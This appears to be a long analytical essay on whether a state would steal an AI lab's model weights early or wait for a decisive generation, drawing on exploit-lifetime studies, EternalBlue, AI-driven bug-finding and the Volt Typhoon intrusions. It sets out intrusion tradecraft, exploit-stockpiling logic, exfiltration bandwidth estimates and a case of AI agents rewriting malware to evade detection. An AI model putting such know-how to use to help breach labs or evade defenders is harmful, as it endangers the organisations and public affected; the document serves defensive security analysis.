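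By contrast, losses of the kind Paulson and Griffin have in mind favor waiting, at least if a later theft would bring no greater losses than an early one. Suppose discovery and retaliation would cause the state a loss equal to half of what today's model is worth. By waiting, the state postpones that loss and may never incur it, so the growth needed to justify waiting falls from 59 percent to about 29 percent.

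These figures are per generation, so they depend on how long a generation lasts. If access has a 70 percent chance of lasting a year and a new generation arrives every six months, the next model needs to be worth only 26 percent more than the current one to justify waiting. Axelrod noted in 1979 that a resource that decays with time loses more between important events when those events are far apart, as in peacetime, and that this is a reason to use it sooner. Faster AI progress shortens the gap between generations, which reduces the loss from skipping one.

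### Why steady growth would mean never stealing

The rule has the odd consequence that, at any steady rate of growth, the state should never wait for a while and then steal. Suppose that each model is worth twice as much as the last, with the same discount rate and persistence. Then *wPg* is 1.26 and the state should wait. One generation later it faces the same comparison and should wait again, so a state that follows the rule never steals anything. The expected value of a theft planned for the tenth generation from now is about ten times that of stealing today's model, even though the state has less than a 3 percent chance of keeping its access that long. The expected value of a theft planned for the twentieth generation is higher still. If growth is below 59 percent, the state should steal the first model it can.

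Economists have derived similar results. In *Irreversible investment under predictable growth*, Lange and Teulings (2021) study an investor who owns a vacant plot in a booming city and can build on it only once. If rents are growing fast enough, the investor should keep postponing, however high the rent already is. The investor's reason for waiting differs from the thief's, because it is to let demand grow enough to justify a larger building, but the investor also acts once growth has slowed. *Does Waiting Matter?* restates the textbook rule that a forest owner should fell a tree when its growth rate falls to the discount rate. A thief has to add the risk of losing access to its discount rate, so with the numbers used here it should steal when growth falls to 59 percent per generation.

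The critics' argument therefore works only if something ends the wait. One possibility is that the value of the models jumps and then nearly levels off. Suppose that five successive models are worth 1, 1.5, 2.25, 20 and 22. At the first generation, the expected values of planning to steal each of them are about 1, 0.95, 0.89, 5.0 and 3.5. The state should wait for the fourth, which is the decisive model in the critics' sense, and steal it immediately, since the fifth is only slightly better. If the state looked only one generation ahead, it would mistakenly steal the first model, because the second is not worth waiting for.

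A state that foresees such a jump has to judge whether it is large enough and close enough to justify waiting. The table shows the minimum value a future model must have, as a multiple of today's, if the state can steal only once and has a discount rate of 0.9.

| Generations until the better model | Persistence 0.5 | Persistence 0.7 | Persistence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
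| 3 | 11 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 54 | 10 | 2.9 |

If access is durable, a modest improvement justifies a long wait. If access has only an even chance of surviving each generation, a model five generations away must be worth 54 times as much as one stolen now. If the state also has only a 50 percent chance of recognizing the decisive model in time, that model must be worth twice the figure in the table.

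Waiting may also reduce that doubt. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. On average, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. A state with a single chance to steal a model gains in the same way if it can first learn whether the next model is a major advance.

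Pindyck adds that waiting is worth less when the opportunity is about to expire or a competitor may take it first. A thief's opportunity can expire if the laboratory improves its defenses. Suppose models double in value each generation and the laboratory will have defenses the state cannot breach by the time it builds the fifth. The state should wait for the fourth and steal it. If the state does not know when these defenses will arrive, the risk has the same effect as lower persistence. A 20 percent chance in each generation that they arrive reduces a persistence of 0.7 to 0.56, and a doubling in value is then barely enough to justify waiting.

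### Growth and persistence may not be independent

The value of stolen weights may not rise at all. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead use far more computing power each time they run a model. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls by about a factor of four each year for a model of fixed ability, and would still have to pay the large cost of running it. On those assumptions, *g* is about 0.25 a year, and a state that wants the weights should take them immediately. But the savings on training don't capture how useful the model is to the thief. A state that expects a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, as in Banerjee's example, may value the next generation much more highly even if it costs no more to train.

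The calculations above also hold persistence constant while the AI models improve. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) criticize this family of mathematical models, including Axelrod and Iliev's, for treating the abilities of attacker and defender as fixed. They study how a laboratory should release an AI model that helps both sides find software flaws, and calculate that defenders do best if they get the model first, while attackers are still a generation behind.

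A laboratory always has its newest model before anyone else and can use it to search its own systems for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev reasoned that a greater effort to find flaws lowers persistence and leads attackers to use their resources sooner. Persistence could therefore drop just as the models become most valuable. Suppose a state has been waiting because each model is worth twice the last, but it expects the next model to reduce persistence from 0.7 to 0.4. Then *wPg* falls from 1.26 to 0.72, and the state should steal the current model.

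## Exploits kept secret: EternalBlue and the effect of AI bug-finding

The mathematical model's persistence values were assumptions, but for exploits they can be checked against evidence. The history of EternalBlue shows how one government lost an exploit it had kept secret for years, and two studies from 2017 estimate how often outsiders find a secret flaw. Both studies predate the AI systems that began finding flaws in very large numbers in 2026.

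### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it and kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for several years so that the agency could keep using it. In 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. The NSA feared that EternalBlue was among them, so it told Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

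Many Windows users had not installed the patch when WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands a ransom, began to spread on May 12. It used EternalBlue and infected more than 300,000 computers. In June other attackers used the same exploit in a campaign aimed mainly at Ukraine. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized the US government for stockpiling flaws that it often could not protect and compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles.

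The comparison is inexact, because stealing an exploit only copies it, and the owner can still use it. EternalBlue stopped working against up-to-date computers because Microsoft patched the flaw at the NSA's prompting. A state that suspects a theft has to choose between giving up the exploit and leaving its own citizens exposed to whoever has the copy. A patient attacker might face that choice a month before the decisive model appears. If it gave up the exploit, it could still use it against anyone slow to install the patch, but an AI laboratory is probably not among the slowest.

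Nobody outside the NSA seems to have found the EternalBlue flaw independently in all those years. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that other attackers had already discovered and used only one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against reading much into that proportion, since outsiders don't know what share of the NSA's stock leaked. But theft can deprive a state of many exploits at once, which rediscovery usually doesn't. A state with ten exploits in reserve is well protected against the chance discovery of any one of them, but hardly protected against a break-in if it keeps them all in the same place.

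Symantec found that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye was using variants of some of the NSA's tools at least a year before the leak. *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec's announcement on Scoop, describes this as the first case the company had seen of a group recovering unknown exploits and tools that had been used against it. But CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team, considered it unknown how the group had obtained them. If Symantec is right, a state that uses an exploit may be giving the target a chance to copy it.

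### Two measurements that disagree

The best evidence on how long exploits last comes from a private research group that let RAND study its collection. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analyzed about 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. The dates were good enough to estimate life expectancy for 127 of the exploits.

An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after its flaw was discovered, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Individual exploits varied much more. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart looked for traits that would predict a long life, such as the type of flaw or the software affected, and found no statistically significant ones, although the sample may have been too small to reveal them.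 A state therefore can't reliably identify the durable exploits and save only those.

If the risk of loss were the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean a persistence of about 0.87 a year. That is well above the 0.7 used in several of the earlier examples and favors waiting. But over a three-year wait, a newly discovered exploit would have a little over a 60 percent chance of surviving, and a state that needed three different exploits would have about a one in four chance of still having all of them. Ablon and Bogart advise attackers to rely on a specific zero-day mainly for short-term plans, though they also think a few spares may be enough because most flaws last so long.

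*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* separately measured rediscovery, the share of a stock of secret flaws that outsiders would find and disclose within a given time. The median was 5.76 percent for one year and 0.87 percent for 90 days. Over the full 14 years of data it was 40 percent, so a rate quoted without its time span can be made to look high or low.

Herr and colleagues found much higher rediscovery rates in public records. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it, which was true of 12.7 percent.

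| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the flaws | One private group that builds exploits | Public and company records of reported flaws |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds the flaw and discloses it | A second party reports the flaw, normally before the repair is public |
| Rate within 90 days | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

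Much of the disagreement probably comes from which flaws each team studied. Somebody found and reported every flaw in the public records, and a flaw that one bug hunter can find, a second can probably find too. The private collection also includes flaws that no outsider ever found. Its owners chose the collection's flaws for use in operations, sometimes after long manual searches of code that automated tools had already covered. About 60 percent of these flaws were in software whose code is not public, mostly Microsoft's, whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source software. Many companies also pay for reports of flaws, which attracts more people to the same code.

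Both sets of figures have weaknesses. Herr and colleagues lowered their rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points after finding that some apparent duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice. The true rates may be higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw the maker has already fixed, and so the study could observe little rediscovery after a fix became public. RAND's rate is based on about nine usable exploits a year, all from a single group. It varied so much from year to year that its standard deviation was larger than its median.

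For a state's reserve, the RAND figures are the better guide, because Ablon and Bogart studied exploits that people had built to use. The risk of rediscovery could still be higher than they estimated, because they compared one private collection with public disclosures and could not see how often two governments hold the same flaw. A second government that finds a flaw and keeps it secret does no immediate harm to the first, but if it uses the flaw carelessly, both may lose it. In July 2017 Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that estimate from the revised paper, saying that no public research had established how government-held flaws differ from others.

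### Why a state keeps buying and collecting flaws

Exploits can last nearly seven years on average and still be compatible with Smeets's view that cyberweapons are transitory, meaning that they can do harm only for a limited time. Besides an exploit, a cyberweapon needs access to its target and a payload, the part that does the damage, and it can fail when any of these stops working. Smeets argues that a weapon's useful life depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on the technology. The same exploit may last for years against a neglected factory network but for a much shorter time against an AI laboratory that keeps replacing its systems.

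Smeets concludes that this favors great powers and that cyber programs need to be funded differently from conventional weapons. A missile can sit in a bunker for decades at modest cost. But an intelligence service that wants to be able to break into a particular target in three years has to keep paying for new exploits, and only a few governments can do that on a large scale.

China gets part of its supply of software flaws through a legal requirement. Under a regulation that took effect in September 2021, companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes how the ministry shares these reports with the national computer emergency team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian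 intelligence service. The government can therefore learn of a flaw before the company has fixed it. The rule may also reach foreign companies. The Record quoted the security specialist Katie Moussouris in 2021 as warning that Western platforms that pay for bug reports might have to hand over whatever Chinese researchers sent them.

The Ministry of State Security also runs its own database of software flaws, to which 151 private security companies contribute. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers who look for flaws and give the ministry at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. They consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks. It is less clear whether the 2021 rule has led to more attacks. Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the rule a likely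 cause, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

Compulsory reports are a poor source for a long-term reserve of flaws. A company that has just discovered a flaw in its own product will usually repair it, so the state may have only weeks to use it. Cary and Del Rosso compare flaws to raspberries, which go bad fast, and the comparison fits flaws of this kind. The reporting rule does give a patient attacker a good chance of having a fresh flaw to use in whichever month the decisive model appears, so the state would not have to guess years ahead what software the laboratory will be running.

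### AI finds far more flaws than people repair

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Six weeks later *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company wrote that checking flaws, reporting them to the people responsible and getting them repaired had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work.

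Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. On May 22, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects and only 97 repaired, according to a message on Openwall's security mailing list (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by early November Anthropic's list had grown to 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck's September count was 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, so the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

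Not every finding is a flaw that an attacker could use. By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The volunteers who maintain curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe security flaws. In June Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the rediscovery study, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for anyone to judge the data.

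VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its count covers only part of the program. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard and observed that outsiders can see only the open-source findings. Repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products do not appear there. That omission matters because AI laboratories depend on such products. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom and Google among the participants. The number of repairs that could make a state's stored exploits useless is therefore probably well above 217, but nobody has published it.

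A stored exploit keeps working after others discover the flaw it uses, until the target installs a working patch. A long backlog of unpatched flaws therefore leaves much of a state's reserve of exploits usable for now. The backlog may even create new opportunities, since more people know about each flaw before it is patched. AI can both find flaws and write patches, but its patches are less reliable so far. In Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet discusses a study he co-wrote in which about half of the AI-written patches failed.

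### Whether old flaws now die younger

Finding out whether AI has shortened the lives of secret exploits would require repeating RAND's study with exploits that were in storage in 2026, and no such study appears to be public. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Miller, 2026) mentions two striking individual cases, a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and one that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. Both had escaped repeated human reviews and automated tests.

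These cases suggest that the longest-lasting exploits in a reserve are now at risk. In RAND's data, a quarter of exploits lasted more than nine and a half years, presumably because nobody looked in the right place, and an AI system can look almost everywhere. But two old flaws chosen for their age are weak evidence about the average flaw. It is also unclear how many of the flaws that AI finds were in anyone's reserve. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, and knows of attackers using only two of them. Some of the other 440 may have been in a government's collection, but the record doesn't show whether they were.

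The volume of searching supports the same conclusion. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quoted an estimate that in a single month people had found 3 percent of all critical flaws ever recorded, and commented that it was "a new world out there." The estimate came from a social-media post, so the figure itself is weak evidence. Schneier's acceptance of the general picture in November is somewhat better evidence, because he had criticized Anthropic's announcements in June.

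The persistence of a stored exploit is therefore probably lower than the 0.87 a year implied by RAND's data, particularly in the products of large companies that can repair flaws quickly, though no one knows by how much.

### Replacing what a state loses

The same tools help attackers find new flaws. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that a system from the security company Chainguard, using an Anthropic model, confirmed more than a dozen flaws, most of them very serious, in one open-source project in six hours. The article promotes the company's work, and one project may not be typical, but a state needs only one or two such flaws in software its target uses.

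States could already replace exploits before AI became good at finding bugs. Ablon and Bogart found that researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once they had a suitable flaw. They concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. One team of exploit builders told them it preferred its exploits to expire after 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

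Attackers have started to automate other parts of the cycle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software. If a product detected the software, the agents rewrote it until it went undetected again. These were tools for use after a break-in, not zero-day exploits, so the case shows only that attackers can now easily replace this kind of tool once it is detected. According to Anthropic, the group used the company's less capable models, not those in the Mythos class.

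A state does not need an American company's model for such work. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after they turned to DeepSeek and other freely available models. The groups also used the models to write exploit code. The higher volume of attacks does not show that these groups could break into a well-defended laboratory.

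Faster loss and faster replacement of exploits can offset each other. Suppose that a state always wants one working exploit for a certain product and starts looking for another whenever it loses the one it has. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and a replacement takes a year, the state will have a working exploit about 87 percent of the time. If AI reduces the average life to one year and the replacement time to one month, the figure rises to about 92 percent, even though the state would lose almost every exploit it now holds within a few years. If the average life falls to six months and a replacement takes three months, the figure drops to 67 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the state's access depends on how long an exploit lasts compared with the time it takes to replace it.

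How quickly a state can find replacements depends on how many flaws are left. Ablon and Bogart thought the low rate of rediscovery might mean either that flaws are so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are numerous, repairing a few hundred makes little difference to an attacker with a good AI system, but if they are scarce, a defender who searches first may find nearly all that the attacker could. Anthropic's list was still growing by thousands of findings a month in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that open-source software as a whole has a great many flaws left. The small amount of carefully chosen software that guards a model's weights could have few left, because a laboratory can search it with a better model than the attacker has and remove whatever it doesn't need.

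If exploits are easy to replace, the case for waiting is also weaker, because losing one matters less when another will be ready in a month. But the laboratory would tighten its security after discovering a theft, and a new exploit can't undo that. The state would therefore still have reason to wait, mainly to avoid alerting the laboratory and much less to save the exploit.

Defenders therefore need to repair flaws, but repairs give no lasting assurance that a state has run out of ways in. Ablon and Bogart recommended in 2017 that defenders assume someone will break in and design their systems to contain the damage. They said the isolation had to be physical, because their collection included exploits for the software that separates virtual machines from one another. The SL5 task force's proposed limits on outgoing data fit that advice, because they do not depend on knowing which exploit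 the attacker has.

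## Volt Typhoon: access held for a future crisis

How long an intruder can keep access to a network is a separate question from how long an exploit stays secret. The best public evidence on keeping access comes from Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese state. They accuse it of pre-positioning, which means entering a network in peacetime in order to act there in a future crisis. None of Axelrod and Iliev's four cases showed a government holding a resource back for years. Volt Typhoon does seem to have held access back, but the crisis has not come, so nobody knows whether the access would work when China needed it.

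### What the agencies reported

Microsoft and US intelligence partners publicly described Volt Typhoon in May 2023. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI said in a joint advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, that they now had "high confidence" that the intruders' aim was disruption. They had confirmed intrusions on the American mainland and in US territories, including the Pacific island of Guam, mainly in the communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater sectors.

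They based this judgment on the choice of victims, which did not fit ordinary espionage, and on what the intruders did after getting in. Once the intruders had working accounts, they did little except explore the network and keep their access current. They were also trying to get from office computers to operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping water. At one victim, they had reached one control system and were in a position to move to another.

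Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined the advisory, but only the U.S. agencies made the high-confidence judgment. Canada's cyber center thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower than the threat to the United States, and its Australian and New Zealand counterparts wrote only that their countries could be vulnerable to similar activity.

At some victims, the American agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years, or since early 2019 at the latest, though Bamber and Shelley date the campaign only from mid-2021. Five years is the longest stay the agencies reported, and they gave no average. If the group had broken into 200 networks at the same time and lost half of its remaining footholds every year, about six would still last five years. A few very long stays are therefore compatible with a persistence as low as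 0.5 a year. A thief interested in one particular company would care much more about the typical stay than about the longest.

The group stayed hidden mostly by looking like ordinary staff. CISA and its partners found that it rarely used malware after breaking in. Instead, it logged in with real accounts and used administrative tools already on the machines. It may sometimes have kept to office hours to avoid raising an alarm.

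But stolen accounts expire, so the intruders had to return. They probably copied one victim's account records three times in four years, and another's twice in nine months. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker that leaves a resource unused finds out later whether it still works, but Volt Typhoon had to keep working to preserve its access, and each visit gave someone another chance to notice it. An attacker that relies on stolen accounts therefore risks exposure while it waits, even if it steals nothing of value.

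### Nine months in Littleton

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serve two Massachusetts towns about 30 miles northwest of Boston. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) dates the start of the intrusion to February 2023. The intruders entered through a firewall flaw that had been public for about a year, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, so they did not need a zero-day exploit.

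On a Friday afternoon the week before Thanksgiving, Nick Lawler of the Littleton utility got a call from a man who said he was from the FBI. According to the American Public Power Association, the caller said Littleton was one of about 200 infrastructure organizations that Volt Typhoon had entered, and asked Lawler to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler suspected a scam and called the local FBI office himself, but he was still not convinced after the call. Federal agents arrived at the utility on Monday.

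SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives a slightly longer stay than these dates suggest. The call probably came on November 17, which was 262 to 289 days after the intruders arrived, depending on the day in February. The stay could have reached 300 days if the utility took a few more weeks to remove them.

Littleton had already begun installing a monitoring system from Dragos, which secures industrial equipment, and now hurried to finish. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* reports that the company found the intruders moving between machines close to the control equipment. Accounts differ on whether they got any further. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* says they were inside the operational network for nearly a year, while MITRE says the separation between Littleton's networks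 kept them out. That separation cannot have been complete, because Dragos lists mixed office and control traffic among the utility's problems.

The intruders took information about the control systems but no sensitive customer data. The utility then changed its network layout so that what they had learned would no longer help them.

Littleton had a small staff and could see little of its own network, and there is no sign that it would have found the intruders without the FBI's call. Once it knew about them, it could remove them. The FBI had also identified about 200 victims by then, so the group's footholds were not independent of one another. Once somebody recognized the group's method, it could fail at many of the victims at once.

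### Routers, warnings and searches

Volt Typhoon hid the origin of its traffic by sending it through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the group's software from hundreds of these routers and cut their connection to the rest of the group's network. The Justice Department acknowledged in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* that the protection was temporary because restarting a router would undo it. Most of the routers were also so old that their makers no longer fixed flaws in them.

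The group was already building a replacement. Black Lotus Labs, the security research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, saw it in regular use in November 2023, shortly before the FBI acted. The team calls it Silent Train and described it publicly in *Silent Train* (2026). The hackers assemble a chain of hijacked devices, use it to enter a single target and then discard it. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Michael Horka, as saying that "there isn't one network to take down" and that the group can rebuild a chain in less than two minutes.

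Other Chinese groups have made a similar change. In April 2026, agencies from ten countries, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), issued *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*. The NCSC believed that most hacking groups linked to China were using networks of hijacked devices and that the networks' operators constantly renewed them.

Warning the victims was probably more effective than attacking the routers, because it let them search for intruders who were already inside. After the February 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners told the NSA that they had found Volt Typhoon and asked for help. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of organizations over three years, and some of the investigations that followed uncovered zero-day exploits, with four confirmed cases and one likely one by the team's count. The group therefore lost exploits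 as well as access to networks when it was exposed.

### Whether the campaign failed

At a New York conference in July 2025, Kristina Walter, who directed the NSA's center for working with private companies on cybersecurity, said Volt Typhoon had wanted to stay quietly in American networks until it needed to disrupt them. "The good news is, they really failed," she said, in remarks reported by The Record. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, agreed. He said publicity had forced the Chinese hackers to pull back and give up methods they had been using, but that the United States would never dismantle China's hacking apparatus.

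Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, gave a much bleaker account in February 2026. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes him saying that "they're still very active" and that there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find." He thought several of the largest electricity companies could detect and remove the group, but many water utilities would never be able to. He expected part of the country's infrastructure to stay compromised.

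Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Walter and Leatherman were judging their own agencies' work and Lee sells the monitoring that he says the utilities lack. Their statements also conflict less than they seem to. Walter was talking about a campaign that depended on staying unnoticed, which the agencies did expose at many victims, while Lee meant the group's continued break-ins afterward and the places where nobody has looked.

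Later events support Lee's view that the group survived. In October 2025, three months after Walter spoke, the White House was still working to "assess exposure and mitigate the damage," it told CBS News. A year later Black Lotus Labs described an operation that had continued since 2023 and had reached government networks, telecommunications companies and defense contractors. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said it also affected Energy Department facilities. The number of remaining footholds is unknown, and officials told The Record that any total they gave would probably be too low.

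China most likely lost many footholds and replaced at least some of them. It may also have divided up the work. Dragos (2026) describes a separate group, which it calls Sylvanite, that breaks into utilities and passes the access to the hackers Dragos associates with Volt Typhoon. A state organized this way doesn't need any single foothold to last until the crisis, if it can replace losses quickly and one utility is as useful a target as another.

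### China's denials and a reported hint

China denies hacking American infrastructure. Its officials have usually blamed the Volt Typhoon intrusions on a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story from April 2025. The Journal reported that at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan.

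The Journal, as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. The Journal's story relies on unnamed sources.

If the Americans understood the hint correctly, China was getting some use out of its access without attacking anything. Fear of blackouts and broken water systems might make the United States more hesitant to defend Taiwan, but only if American leaders know about the danger. A state that plans to steal a model gains nothing from such a hint. The laboratory would search its systems, and the state would probably lose its access.

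### How far the case applies to an AI laboratory

Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that a state would be patient enough to wait. China appears to have funded years of work on access that would be fully useful only in a war that may never happen. Stealing a frontier model that will probably exist within a few years is a less speculative goal for the same effort.

The group also relies on ordinary accounts. AI laboratories rebuild their systems often, which should remove malicious software hidden on old machines. Rebuilding does less to remove an intruder who logs in as an employee, because the employee's account normally works on the new machines too. Also requiring a physical security key at login protects better against stolen passwords, and CISA and its partners included login checks that resist such theft among the first steps they recommended. Even these checks don't stop a recruited employee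 who has their own key.

An attacker could get around a laboratory's own defenses through its suppliers. Zetter (2026) notes in *Silent Train* that Volt Typhoon has targeted companies that manage other organizations' computers, presumably for their access to their customers. The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access showed that laboratories have the same weakness to some degree.

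The analogy is much weaker evidence that a state would pass up an early theft. Cutting off an American town's water in peacetime would bring China little and might start a war, so Volt Typhoon loses almost nothing by waiting. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the stakes are close to zero until the crisis comes. A state that puts off stealing a frontier model, however, gives up something it could use immediately.

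Volt Typhoon often took what it could use immediately. The intruders at Littleton took information about control systems in 2023, and in 2025 Dragos saw the group extracting configuration files and studying what would make industrial processes shut down. This information would help in planning an attack, but some of the other material has more obvious intelligence value. Horka told Zetter that the hackers had taken documents about military operations, and that he considered the campaign a combination of espionage and pre-positioning. These accounts differ from those given in 2024, when the agencies wrote that they had seen the group steal credentials but little else, and a speaker at a congressional hearing said the hackers were not trying to steal data.

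A state inside an AI laboratory might do the same, copying research documents for years and leaving the weights for later. This would still fit the critics' argument, since copying documents is harder to detect than copying weights, but not a version in which the state takes nothing until the decisive model arrives. Copying the documents would also give the laboratory some chance of catching the state.

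China would have considerable control over when a crisis over Taiwan began, so it could tolerate losing some of its access and renew it in the weeks before. But the developer of a decisive AI model decides when to train it and may tell nobody outside the company. A state planning to steal the model would therefore have to keep its access working continuously, or be able to restore it soon after learning that the model exists.

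The United States has at least 150,000 separate water systems, according to Axios' *China's attacks on U.S. infrastructure aren't going anywhere* (2024). China could lose access to most of those it has entered and still cause serious trouble with the rest. Haugh, a former director of the NSA, told CBS News that if China would go after a small provider like Littleton, "every target is on the list." A decisive model, by contrast, may exist at only one company, in which case access to another company's network would be of little use. Partial success would also help a thief less, because half of a model's weights would probably be useless, while disrupting half of the intended utilities might still do about half of the harm.

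A leading AI laboratory is probably watched more closely than Littleton was, because it has more money and security staff, and the government has more reason to watch over a handful of AI companies than over any one of thousands of utilities. Monitoring seems to make a large difference. Dragos reports that in 2025, industrial organizations with a full view of their control systems contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. But these figures can't predict how quickly a laboratory would find a spy, because a spy tries to stay hidden, whereas a ransomware attacker eventually demands payment.

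Volt Typhoon also got into well-funded organizations. The victims of Silent Train included defense contractors, telecommunications companies and satellite operators, and many heard about the intrusion from Lumen. These companies resemble an AI laboratory more than Littleton does. Zetter reports that the hackers often stayed for only a few hours or minutes and then erased their tracks. But they also took credentials that could let them return.

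To disrupt a water utility, an intruder needs working access only long enough to send the harmful commands. If the utility discovers the intrusion a few minutes later, it might recover sooner, but the water would already be off. Someone stealing a model has to copy an enormous file out of the network, and a laboratory that notices in time can cut the connection before the copy is complete.

Volt Typhoon's usual visits would be too short to copy such a file over an ordinary connection. Its sessions through Silent Train averaged about four hours, according to Horka's figures in Kapko. A good home connection, at 100 megabits per second, would move about 180 gigabytes in that time. The fictional Agent-3 in *AI 2027* takes up 10 terabytes, so stealing it would take 56 such sessions. A state would presumably look for a faster route, and it could compress the file, but Volt Typhoon's years of quiet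 logins never required either step. The group's record is therefore good evidence that a state can keep watching a network for a long time, but much weaker evidence that it could then steal a model.

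## Whether a single generation of model can be strategically decisive

Unlike Volt Typhoon, a state that chooses not to steal a frontier model gives up something it could use immediately. It therefore needs good reason to expect a later model to be worth far more, and researchers disagree about whether any single generation could be worth that much more.

### How a lead could become decisive

The standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources that would allow its holder to take over the world. In Bostrom's account, whether anyone gains one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Rivals in past technology races were usually months or years apart, so if the change takes only days or weeks, the first project will probably complete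 it before a second one begins. If it takes decades, others will have time to catch up, partly by copying. The decisive generation would be the model that sets off a very fast change, and a thief might have only days to take it.

A model that would let one side win a war over Taiwan would be worth years of waiting, even to an intelligence service that doubts that AI could bring world domination. But the theories of world domination are the most developed accounts of how one model could matter so much more than its predecessors.

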